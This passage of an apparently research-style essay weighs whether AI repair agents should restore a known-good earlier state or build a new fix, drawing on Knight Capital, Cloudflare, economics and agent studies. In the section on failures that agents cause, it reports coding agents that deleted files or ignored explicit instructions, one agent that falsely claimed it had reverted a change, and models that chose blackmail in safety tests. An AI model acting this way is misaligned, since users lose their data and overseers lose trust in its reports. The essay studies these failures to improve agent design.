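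Of the several good answers to the test that Bostrom and Ord discuss, three matter for repairs. Changing a value may be more trouble than the improvement is worth. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Some process may also have adjusted the value to its surroundings, as evolution has probably done with the size of the heart relative to the body. This third answer fails if the surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar helped people who might starve, but it harms people who can easily buy chocolate. Likewise, a connection limit that engineers have tuned over several years is good evidence of the right limit only for the kind of traffic they had during those years.

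"Status quo" can mean the present value or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and a second version of the test separates the two. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water supply will make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent treatment can cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and because the treatment is permanent, intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to stop the rise, which suggests that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

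The shop can use this test too. Suppose a sale is about to double the traffic, and the engineers raise the limit from 500 to 1,000 to keep the same spare capacity. If they see no reason to go back to 500 when the sale ends, then 1,000 was probably the better limit all along, and an agent that restores 500 because it is the older value is showing status quo bias. If idle connections use memory that the database needs, the engineers do have a reason to go back.

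### Knight Capital and the difference set

A recent change may cause a failure without being the thing that an agent should undo. On 1 August 2012 this happened to Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the history. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US financial markets.)

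1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had a function called Power Peg, which a marker on an order, called a flag, switched on. A counter stopped the function once it had filled the customer's order.
2. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
3. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would not have known when to stop.
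4. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code was a replacement for Power Peg and reused its flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent orders to the market without stopping.

Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began to fail the same way as the eighth. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

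| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | works | never stops sending orders |
| New | works | works |

The old code, Power Peg, had been harmless for years because nobody sent it orders with the flag on. Knight's engineers restored the code but not the old orders, so seven more servers ran Power Peg on flagged orders, the one combination that fails. The old state was known to be safe only with the old orders. Power Peg's long survival was not evidence that it worked, for the same reason that the far-away vase was not evidence of Alice's wishes.

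An agent comparing the eighth server's software on 31 July and 1 August would have found no difference, because the defect dated from 2005 and the trigger was in the incoming orders. The second premise therefore holds only if the comparison covers the system's inputs as well as its code and settings.

Other anchored repairs would probably have worked. Copying the code from the seven healthy servers to the eighth would have removed the fault. Knight could also have restored the old code everywhere and refused the new orders. The failure is therefore evidence against restoring only half of a past state, and much weaker evidence against using a reference at all. An agent could have discovered the danger by sending one flagged order to the old code on a server disconnected from the market.

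That is easy to see afterwards. Knight's engineers had a new release and a sudden failure, and Hilton would advise undoing the release. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on a blog about running large websites, warns against using the SEC's order to explain the accident. The SEC's job was to list broken rules, and its order leaves out what the engineers saw and what choices they weighed. The post also warns against judging a decision by the size of the loss that followed. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss came from the rollback, and one case can't show how often rollbacks do harm.

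### Partial restoration and the second best

The third premise is that returning to a working state is easy to check and to reverse. Checking is easiest after a full rollback, because the agent can compare the service with Monday's records. If the agent restores only the limit, it creates a combination nobody has seen run, and it loses part of the evidence for returning to Monday's state.

How easily engineers can reverse a repair depends more on the checkpoint than on the reference. They can switch off a new cache about as quickly as they can change a limit back, but a rollback may be hard to reverse if the old version has overwritten data it couldn't read.

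In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily the best remaining choice. Their result, the general theory of second best, applies when people can restore only part of an ideal arrangement. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who is making a chocolate cake but forgot to buy chocolate. The cook should choose another recipe or go to a bakery instead of following the rest of the recipe.

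Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem is about mathematical optimisation in general. The problem is to choose values of x₁, …, xₙ that maximise a function F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, which limits the possible combinations. The best value of each variable usually depends on the others, so if something holds x₁ away from its best value, the best values of the rest will usually change too.

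Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, analyzes a small economy with three equally important goods, where the ideal is to tax none of them. One good has a tax that nobody can remove, a second has a tax that the government can change, and the third is untaxed.

| Fixed tax on the first good | Best tax on the second | Removing the second tax does harm if it is below |
|---|---|---|
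| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 61% |

The fixed tax makes people buy too little of the first good and too much of the other two. A moderate tax on the second good moves some spending back to the first. Removing this second tax leaves people worse off, even though it brings one more tax to its ideal value of zero.

The same can happen in the shop. Suppose its database accepts 500 connections in total. On Monday the service ran on one server with a limit of 500. By Thursday it runs on ten servers, and the engineers have given each a limit of 50, so the total is unchanged. Each server handles 40 requests a second and needs only eight connections, so these limits aren't causing the timeouts. An agent that restores the old limit on every server allows up to 5,000 connections, ten times what the database accepts. The servers won't open that many until something slows the database down,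 so the repair may look harmless at first. With ten servers the best limit is 50, and the agent should restore 500 only if it also goes back to one server.

Partial restoration is safer when the restored setting works the same way whatever the other settings are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a related condition. If people describe each state by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the achievable state closest to the ideal is plausibly also the best. Connection limits are not valuable in themselves, so an agent should measure closeness by answered requests and safe data, not by how many settings match Monday's.

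Ng, another economist, had argued that people who don't know which way to move a setting should apply the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replies that, under Ng's own assumptions, it is better to leave the setting where it is. Suppose welfare falls with the square of the distance from the best value, and the present setting is three units away. A step of one unit in the right direction gains 9 − 4 = 5, while a step in the wrong direction loses 16 − 9 = 7. If both directions are equally likely, the step loses 1 on average.

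But Lipsey doubts that the losses keep growing this way. However high a tax on peanuts, the rest of the economy still has value, so the losses must eventually level off. He concludes that there is no general presumption in favor of any policy, including the status quo.

For a repair, the status quo in this argument is Thursday's state. It therefore supports small changes, whether or not they bring the system closer to Monday. If every request already times out, the service may be on the flat part of the curve, where a wrong guess costs little as long as it can't destroy data. (These applications to repair are inferences from the economics.)

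### Hiding the root cause

Many engineers distrust rollbacks because rolling back can hide the root cause. Once the shop is back on Monday's version, customers stop complaining, and nobody feels much pressure to look for the dropped zero.

Knight had a history of quick repairs that fixed only the symptom. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks quoted prices on a Monday morning using test data from a weekend exercise. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its systems in general were protected well enough against erroneous orders. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) again faulted Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents.

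None of those three measures restored an earlier state, so any quick repair can hide a root cause, as the shop's retry-and-cache layer does.

Defenders of rollback reply that it gives engineers time to diagnose the fault. Suppose diagnosis takes 40 minutes, a rollback takes five, and at least 150 requests fail every second until engineers finish whichever they do first. At least 360,000 requests fail if they start with diagnosis, compared with at least 45,000 if they start with the rollback. After rolling back, they can look for the cause on a copy of Thursday's faulty system while customers use Monday's version.

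The reply works only if the agent saves Thursday's settings and logs before it rolls back. Some evidence, such as which requests were holding the 50 connections, disappears when the service restarts. Somebody also has to investigate afterwards, and an agent can help by keeping the incident open until they have. Restoring one setting at a time lets the agent learn which change ended the timeouts, but it leaves customers waiting longer.

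Knight's rollback increased its losses, so it gave the staff no extra time to find the fault. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses without a reference state or a diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

### A decision model

The premises are all matters of degree, so an agent has to weigh them against each other. In this invented example, an agent loses 1 point for searching for a reference and 10 points for a failed repair. A reference is valid if it would still work under present conditions, and q is the probability that it is valid. An anchored repair succeeds 90% of the time if the reference is valid and 20% of the time if it isn't. A repair from scratch succeeds 60% of the time and needs no search.

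- **Anchored repair:** the chance of success is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q. The expected loss is 1 + 10(0.8 − 0.7q) = 9 − 7q.
- **Repair from scratch:** the expected loss is 10 × 0.4 = 4.

Anchored repair has an expected loss of 9 − 7q, where q is the probability that the reference is valid, and repair from scratch has an expected loss of 4. Anchoring is therefore better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Its expected loss is 2.7 at q = 0.9 and 5.5 at q = 0.5. If the agent restores the reference without checking it, a reference that is as likely to be stale as valid is worse than none.

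Suppose a failed repair from scratch causes a loss of 20, perhaps because nobody knows how to remove it. The expected loss from repairing from scratch rises to 8, and anchoring has the lower expected loss whenever q is above 1/7, or about 14%. This large shift depends on the third premise. If a failed anchored repair also causes a loss of 20, as it might have at Knight, the expected loss from anchoring is 1 + 20(0.8 − 0.7q) = 17 − 14q, and the threshold goes back up to 9/14, or about 64%.

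The agent can also test the reference before deciding whether to restore it. Suppose the test adds no loss and is always right, and a failure again means a loss of 10. If the reference is valid, which has probability q, the agent restores it, for an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1. Otherwise it works out a new repair, for a loss of 4. 1 more for the search brings the total to 1 + q + 4(1 − q) = 5 − 3q. This is lower than the 9 − 7q from restoring by default for every q below 1, and lower than the 4 from always working out a new repair whenever q is above 1/3. Testing first is therefore better than a new repair in many cases where restoring by default is not. Real tests take time and make mistakes, which reduces the advantage.

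### What changes as agents improve

The fourth premise gets weaker as agents get better at working out repairs. The table shows how high q must be for anchoring to be the better choice if only the success rate of repairs from scratch changes and the penalty for a failed anchored repair stays at 10.

| Success rate from scratch | When a failure from scratch costs 10 | When it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
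| 50% | above 57% | any value |
| 60% | above 71% | above 14% |
| 70% | above 86% | above 43% |
| 80% | never | above 71% |
| 90% | never | never |

A better agent will probably be better at using references. It may notice that a limit of 50 was set for ten servers, or that an old program will misread a new flag. Suppose its success rate rises to 85% from scratch and 98% with a valid reference, while an invalid reference still works 20% of the time. Each failure adds 10 to the loss, and a search adds 0.1. If q is the probability that the reference is valid, restoring without checking has an expected loss of 8.1 − 7.8q, against 1.5 for a repair from scratch, so it is better only if q is above about 85%. If the agent checks the reference first and repairs from scratch when it is invalid, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.6 − 1.3q, which is below 1.5 when q is above about 8%.

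In this example, as agents become more capable, they have less reason to restore by default and more reason to look for information first. Even a very capable agent can't work out some facts by reasoning alone. It can calculate that the shop needs 80 connections, but it has to check a record or ask a colleague to find out whether somebody lowered the limit on purpose.

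## What experiments and incident records show

The decision model used invented success rates. Real rates would have to come from incident records or experiments. Most of these that exist test only one premise of the argument for restoring first.

### Production incidents

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied why severe failures of a large Microsoft cloud service happened and how engineers ended them. Satarin (2023), in slides of the same title, describes the sample as 152 Microsoft Teams incidents, all with a complete postmortem (a written review after the event). Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended nearly 80% without fixing either. Rolling back, adding capacity and moving traffic elsewhere together ended more than 40%. Engineers can evidently end many failures without repairing the cause. But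 these figures count only what ended each incident, so they leave out rollbacks that engineers tried first without success.

Engineers also choose rollback when they expect it to work, which inflates its success rate in the records. Suppose half of a company's incidents follow a release. Rolling back resolves 90% of those and 10% of the others, while a new fix resolves 60% of either kind. If engineers roll back only after releases, their records will show a 90% success rate for rollbacks and 60% for new fixes. An agent that always rolled back because of these records would resolve only 50% of incidents, compared with 75% for the engineers, who first check whether the incident followed a release.

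Some incidents end for reasons unrelated to the repair. *Incidents*, a practitioner's blog post, reports that over 40% of the incidents its writer examined resolved themselves while people were still investigating. If someone had started a rollback a few minutes before the recovery, people would have credited the rollback. Such incidents don't usually get a postmortem, so a sample drawn only from postmortems will miss many of them.

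There is an error rate for new fixes, but no matching figure for rollbacks. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of four operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were wrong, and 27% of the wrong ones were written by developers who had never touched the files before. This supports the premise that a repairer's own understanding is unreliable. But a success rate of 76% to 85% is high for the decision model, where 80% was enough to make restoring without a check the worse choice if all failures are equally bad. An engineer in the middle of an outage probably does worse than these developers, who were not under time pressure.

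Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, describes one successful restoration in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software reads. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software failed across the network from 11:20 UTC. Engineers first suspected an attack. At 13:37 they concentrated on restoring an earlier version of the file. They stopped producing new files, tested that the software recovered with an old one, and sent it to the whole network. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

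The known-good file worked, but the team needed more than two hours to learn which part of a large system to restore. Half an hour before they turned to the file, they had moved two services to an earlier version of the proxy, the program that passes on customers' traffic. This reduced the damage but didn't end it, because the earlier version had the same weakness. They also had to stop the source of the bad files, since a new one could appear every five minutes and replace the restored one. Knight Capital's rollback, by contrast, increased its losses, and two outages can't show which result is more common.

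The state just before a failure may already contain the fault, as it did at Google in June 2025. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reviews an analysis of 256 incidents in four systems, which found that about 38% of the harmful software changes had made a system less able to tolerate later faults. Ordinary monitoring misses such changes because the faults that expose them may occur much later.

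### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Experiments can avoid the selection problem, because researchers can give the same faults to different versions of an agent. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did this with a group of AI agents that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes repairs that fail. The system scores the severity of a state s as

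μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair then works much like a database transaction:

1. The system blocks other changes and records the present state as a checkpoint.
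2. The repair agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. If the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.
4. If alerts remain, requests still fail or components are unhealthy, the repair agent tries another plan. It may retry up to nine times.

The severity score can rise while a plan is running. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops three copies of a program, installs a new version and starts them again. The score goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the change stays. In another, the new version is bad and the score reaches 30, so the undo agent brings the system back to 15. A finished attempt therefore can't leave the system with a higher score than it started with.

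This guarantee assumes that undo restores the checkpoint exactly. STRATUS either refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when programs keep their own data or deal with outside systems. The guarantee also covers only what the score measures. If the shop's agent added the retry-and-cache layer, the alerts would clear and the layer would stay, as would a rollback that reopened the security hole.

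The researchers tested three versions, all using the model GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Undo may have helped so much because it let each attempt start from the original state. If each such attempt had the same 2-in-13 chance as the first, and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − (11/13)¹⁰ = 81% of the time. The full system's 69% is somewhat below this rough estimate. Without undo, eight or nine further attempts solved only one more problem, and Chen and colleagues think this is because each failed repair left the system in a worse state.

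But STRATUS returned to the state just before the attempted repair, which still contained the original fault. The experiment supports the premise that a repair is safer when the agent can reverse it, and so supports checkpoints. It is not evidence for known-good references, because the three versions did not differ in the information they had about the service when it worked.

The sample of 13 problems is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 9 successes is about 39% to 91%. With two weaker models, the full system solved only three problems. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 9 of 18 problems. But in eight ITBench problems, the artificial fault vanished when the agent restarted the affected component, because the tool that injected the fault no longer recognised the component. A wrong setting like the shop's limit of 50 would remain after a restart.

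GPT-4o dates from 2024, and undo helps less when an agent's first attempt usually works. Newer studies don't repeat the comparison. In *OperAID* (2026), as summarised by Balasubramanian, AI agents repaired faults in the core of a 5G mobile network. Giving them tools to inspect and change the live system raised their average success rate from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 trials, and using a larger model did not guarantee success. This supports the premise that an agent's unaided understanding is unreliable, but the agents improved by inspecting the system's present state rather than a past one. *DualLane* (2026) describes a system that uses ready-made, validated plans for frequent problems. After more than a year of use, agents caused errors in 7.1% of cases. The operator that built the system supplied this figure, and there is no comparable rate for agents without such plans.

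### Useful and outdated history

An agent can use a system's history to guide a repair without restoring an earlier state. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent repairs more bugs when it can see the history of the faulty lines. A standard tool, git blame, finds the last saved change to each line. Programmers often assume that this change introduced the bug, which is close to the premise that the fault lies in the difference set. The agent reads the change, then explores the code and writes its own fix.

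The researchers ran the agent with and without this history, using the same model, on 854 bugs in Java programs and 501 in Python programs. History improved repair by 4.4% on the Java bugs and 38.6% on the Python bugs, without a significant increase in cost. It helped more when the agent had imprecise information about the bug's location. The researchers tested this by shifting the reported location by one, three or five lines in a sample of 100 Java bugs. For bugs that needed several separate edits in one file, the agent's success rate fell to zero without history but was still 40% to 56% with it.

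These gains support looking at recent changes first. They provide little evidence about whether to undo those changes, since the agent could keep them and write new code on top. For 28.9% of the Java bugs and 12.6% of the Python bugs, git blame had no lines to trace because the developers' fix only added lines. An older version might have contained those lines, but often nobody had written them yet.

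Outdated information can do harm when an agent mistakes it for current information. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, gave two language models Python functions that already worked and asked for another revision. The models could return the code unchanged. Some runs included a fresh execution trace, which reported the working function's test results. Others included a stale trace from an earlier, faulty version, and the prompt presented this trace as current. The table shows how many of 135 runs (27 functions, five runs each) ended with a broken function.

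| What came with the working function | Broken by the 7B model | Broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh trace | 5 | 4 |
| Stale trace | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| A note that no test result was available | 0 | 10 |

The models are two sizes of Qwen2.5, with about 7 and 14 billion parameters. One function encodes text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places, and the repair had changed that number from 12 to 4. After reading the stale trace, the smaller model changed it back to 12 in all five runs.

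After correction for multiple comparisons, the larger model shows a statistically significant difference between stale and fresh traces, but not between stale traces and neutral text. Some of the damage may therefore come from a tendency to edit whenever the prompt contains more text. None of the smaller model's differences is significant. Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might detect that the report doesn't match the code.

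This experiment shows the danger of using evidence without checking which state of the code it describes. Gao and colleagues recommend attaching a fingerprint of the code to every test report and rejecting any report whose fingerprint doesn't match the current code. When they replayed the recorded runs, this rule blocked all 34 failures. The experiment did not test restoring a good state, because a stale trace describes a state known to be bad.

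Fresh evidence did not make repeated revision safe either. In a separate test, the smaller model had to revise each faulty function three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it. With fresh traces, 82.0% of its functions were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. By the third, 16% of the runs had produced a correct function and then broken it.

Let q be the probability that the present version is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong version, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the probability of being correct by

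(1 − q)α − qβ

A repair attempt is expected to do more harm than good when q, the probability that the code is already correct, is above α/(α + β). Here α is the share of faulty functions the model repairs, and β is the share of working functions it breaks. With fresh traces, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 faulty functions and broke 4 of 135 working ones, so the threshold is 120/124, or about 97%. An agent more confident than this that its code is correct should leave it alone.

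Gao and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the last version to pass the tests and accepts a new one only if it passes too. The saved version is known to be good only as far as the tests check. Starting from working functions, the ordinary agent broke the code in 13 of 135 cases, and the agent using the rule broke none. All 13 breakages came from three functions. Starting from faulty functions, the ordinary agent repaired 100 of 135 and the agent using the rule repaired 93. The researchers could not rule out that the rule lowered overall success by more than their five-point limit. Their trials on 24 bugs in larger projects produced too few finished repairs to be conclusive.

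### Failures that agents cause

Reports of harm done by AI coding agents bear on how far an agent can trust its own model of a system. Balasubramanian's review cites 547 such failures, a count from Al Hasan and Biswas's *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). They collected 16,586 problem reports that users of 13 coding models and tools had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three language models picked out 789 candidates. Human readers confirmed 547 of these as failures and rated 326 of the confirmed failures high or critical in severity. In 134 cases, the agent had deleted or overwritten something without permission, as Kiro reportedly did. In 221, it had ignored an explicit instruction. More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup.

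These counts of complaints don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without harm. Bug fixing may lead the list because people often use agents for it. The reports also don't distinguish anchored repairs from those reasoned from scratch.

One agent relied on an eight-day-old description of a project instead of inspecting the running code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild functions that already existed. The description declared a desired state that was out of date, but the agent treated it as current.

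A return to a working state is easy to check by comparing files, but another case shows that an agent's report of that comparison can be false. A user told an agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, although the changes were still there. After a second mistake crashed the live service, the user had to make an emergency rollback.

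Restoring an earlier state doesn't help if the fault is in the agent's plan. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 95 failed runs from their records, mostly of agents answering questions. By its classification, returning the agent to its own state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Most errors entered early, typically in the first fifth of a run, and became visible much later, so a checkpoint from shortly before the visible failure would usually have contained the error already.

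In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. A reference may therefore help little if the agent doesn't use it. These figures are a model's judgements, and nobody reran the agents to see whether restoring would have worked. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agents' test environment, so they may be a poor guide to repairing live services.

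### Comparing the two kinds of repair

Each result bears on a different premise of the argument for restoring first.

| Premise | Results that support it | Results that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A working state is evidence about a whole combination of settings | Cloudflare's old file worked when engineers tested it | Some systems carry a hidden weakness for a long time before they fail |
| The fault probably lies in the difference set | HAFixAgent repaired more bugs with project history | Many fixes add lines that have no earlier version to blame |
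| A return is easier to check and reverse than a new design | Undo made retries work in STRATUS, though only back to a broken state | Agents have falsely reported that they reverted a change |
| The agent's own model is less reliable than the working state | Human and AI repairers often get new fixes wrong | There is no error rate for anchored repairs of the same faults |

None of these studies gives one group of agents a known-good state, makes another group work from the symptoms alone, and compares their repairs of the same faults. The nearest to it is an experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Patches to Repair Plans*. Their method, ConRAD (also known as O-CRD), uses past fixes as worked exemplars:

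1. Find an older, solved problem in the same project that resembles the new one.
2. Ask a language model whether the old fix is likely to help, and discard it if not.
3. Work backwards from the old fix to a plan that would have led to it, covering which file to look in, which function to change and how to change it.
4. Give this plan to the agent that has to solve the new problem.

On 300 problems from SWE-bench, GPT-4o solved 27.3% without the plans and 37.7% with them. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 27.0% to 35.6%, and GPT-5 from 29.7% to 40.0%. GPT-5, the newest of the three, gained about as much as GPT-4o. Leaving out the second step lowered success by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points, because unsuitable fixes misled the agent.

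For a sample of 100 problems, the researchers replaced the backward plan with other kinds of help. One was a forward search, in which GPT-4o explored possible repairs step by step without knowing which would succeed.

| What GPT-4o received | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A plan worked out backwards from a past fix | 41 |
| No extra help | 34 |
| The past problem and its fix, without a plan | 32 |
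| A plan from forward search | 28 |

The agent solved 13 more problems with the backward plan than with the forward search, which also needed almost ten times as many calls to the model. But the forward search is a weak example of repair from scratch, because the agent did worse with it than in an ordinary attempt with no extra help. The agent solved seven more problems with the backward plan than in an ordinary attempt. Showing it the old fix without a plan didn't help at all, so the benefit depended on working out how the old repair applied to a new case.

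The past fix was also for a different bug, so it could guide the agent, but the agent still had to write new code and had no working version of the broken function to restore. A direct test would need faults for which a working version exists, like the shop's limit of 50. It would also need to include some stale references and some faults outside the difference set, and to count damage that ordinary tests miss, such as a lost security update.

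## Training agents to look for a reference first

In the decision model, testing a reference before deciding what to do was better than restoring it unchecked, and often better than going straight to a new repair. To train an agent to work this way, a developer needs an exact description of the behaviour. Before changing anything, the agent should:

1. Look for states that could serve as a reference, such as a snapshot, a healthy peer, a written definition or the record of a similar repair.
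2. Judge whether each candidate is still valid. This means finding out what worked, when and under what load, and running the state on a copy where possible.
3. Compare the broken system with the best candidate, including the inputs as well as the code and settings.
4. Restore the difference that matters if tests support it, or work out a new repair if no reference is valid. If the records don't show whether a colleague made a change on purpose, ask.

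This proposed definition combines practices from several fields and doesn't favour restoring. An agent that finds that Monday's version also times out under today's traffic, and then writes a new fix, has completed every step, while one that rolls back by reflex has not. Emergency measures that only stop the damage, such as disconnecting Knight Capital's router from the market, come before all four steps. The search also needs a time limit, because customers are waiting.

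### What a passing test rewards

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, with tests as the source of reward. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small model this way on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. Each task has tests that fail before the repair and should pass afterwards, and others that already pass and should go on passing. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and each attempt gets the score

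A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight attempts. Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair the shop. Five begin by opening Monday's record, and of those, three restore the connection limit and two roll back the whole release. The other three attempts add the retry-and-cache layer without opening it. Let R be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

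| What the tests check | Passes among the 5 that opened the record | Passes among the 3 that did not | Effect on opening the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts stop | 5 | 3 | none |
| Timeouts stop and the returns route works | 3 | 3 | less likely |
| The same, with the cache emptied | 3 | 0 | more likely |

If the only test is for timeouts, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. Kim and colleagues discard groups of attempts like this. When the tests also cover the returns route, the six passing attempts score 0.58 each and the two rollbacks score −1.73 each. The scores total −1.73 for the five attempts that opened the record and +1.73 for the three that did not. Training would discourage opening the record because two attempts misused what they found there. Of the three sets of tests, only the one that also catches the new cache's weakness would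 encourage opening the record, and none would detect the reopened security hole.

Kim and colleagues also subtract a little reward for long answers. Opening and comparing records makes an attempt longer, so when all eight attempts pass, a penalty like this would tend to favour the ones that skipped the search.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for predicting the effect of training from such correlations. It tracks features of a model's internal activity while the model trains on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later grew or shrank, though the size of the change varied. Opening a record is much more complex than a single internal feature, and its correlation with reward could change as the agent gets better at using what it finds.

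### Demonstrations with reasons

A developer can train an agent on transcripts of careful repairs instead of waiting for it to look for a reference by chance. Work on a different problem suggests that the transcripts should include the reasons for each step. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in invented dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

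In the shop example, an agent that gives its reasons might explain that Monday's record dates from before the service moved to ten servers, so its limit of 500 could now overload the database. Without reasons, the transcript would show only the commands that open the record and change the limit. No one has tested whether reasons help as much with repairs as with ethical dilemmas.

If every transcript ends with a successful restoration, the agent may learn to restore without checking. Some transcripts should therefore end with the agent rejecting a stale reference, asking a colleague, or finding no reference and working out a new repair.

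The choice of "teacher", the model that writes the training transcripts, also matters because the trained model can pick up its habits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two unwanted behaviours in a Gemini model, blackmail and confusion about dates, largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. A teacher that usually rewrites more than it needs to might therefore pass on that habit even if the developer removes every transcript that shows it.

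### An environment with good and bad references

A developer can also build simulated repairs in which checking a reference affects the result. The following environment is a proposal.

The dropped zero would be a poor fault to train on, because the agent can calculate a high enough limit from the traffic and would learn to ignore the records. Suppose instead that an engineer has mistyped the address of the shop's database. Requests time out because the service is waiting for a machine that doesn't exist, and the agent can't work out the right address by reasoning. The library, log path and returns route have changed as before. Each run uses one of four equally likely versions.

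| Version | What the agent can find | Result of copying the address |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Monday's record, with the right address | The service works |
| Stale | Monday's record, made before engineers moved the database on Wednesday | The old machine answers with old data |
| Misleading | A server labelled "healthy" that developers use for testing | Answers come from a database of invented customers |
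| Absent | No record and no other server | Nothing to copy |

Copying the address ends the timeouts in three of the four versions, but only one of those repairs is right. The agent can check an address safely by using it, on a copy of the service, to look up an order that a customer placed before the fault on Thursday. It can also ask a simulated colleague, who knows the right address. At the end of the run, the agent receives

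Score = S − H − 0.3U − 0.2Q

- S is 1 if the service now gives prompt and correct answers, and otherwise 0.
- H is 1 if the live service saved any new orders in the wrong database, and otherwise 0.
- U is the number of other settings that the agent changed and left changed.
- Q is 1 if the agent asked the colleague, and otherwise 0.

The designer can calculate all of this because they planted the fault and know the right final state. U is like an impact penalty, except that it doesn't count the change the repair needs. In the valid version, restoring the address alone scores 1, while rolling back the whole release scores 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The agent's score depends on what it achieves after opening a record, so opening one earns nothing by itself.

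| Strategy | Valid | Stale | Misleading | Absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy any address it finds, and ask if there is none | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Ask at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Check any address it finds, and ask if none is right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The scoring rule penalizes careless copying, but an agent can skip the search by asking immediately, and it loses only 0.05 on average. Even a small penalty for length could make asking immediately the best strategy.

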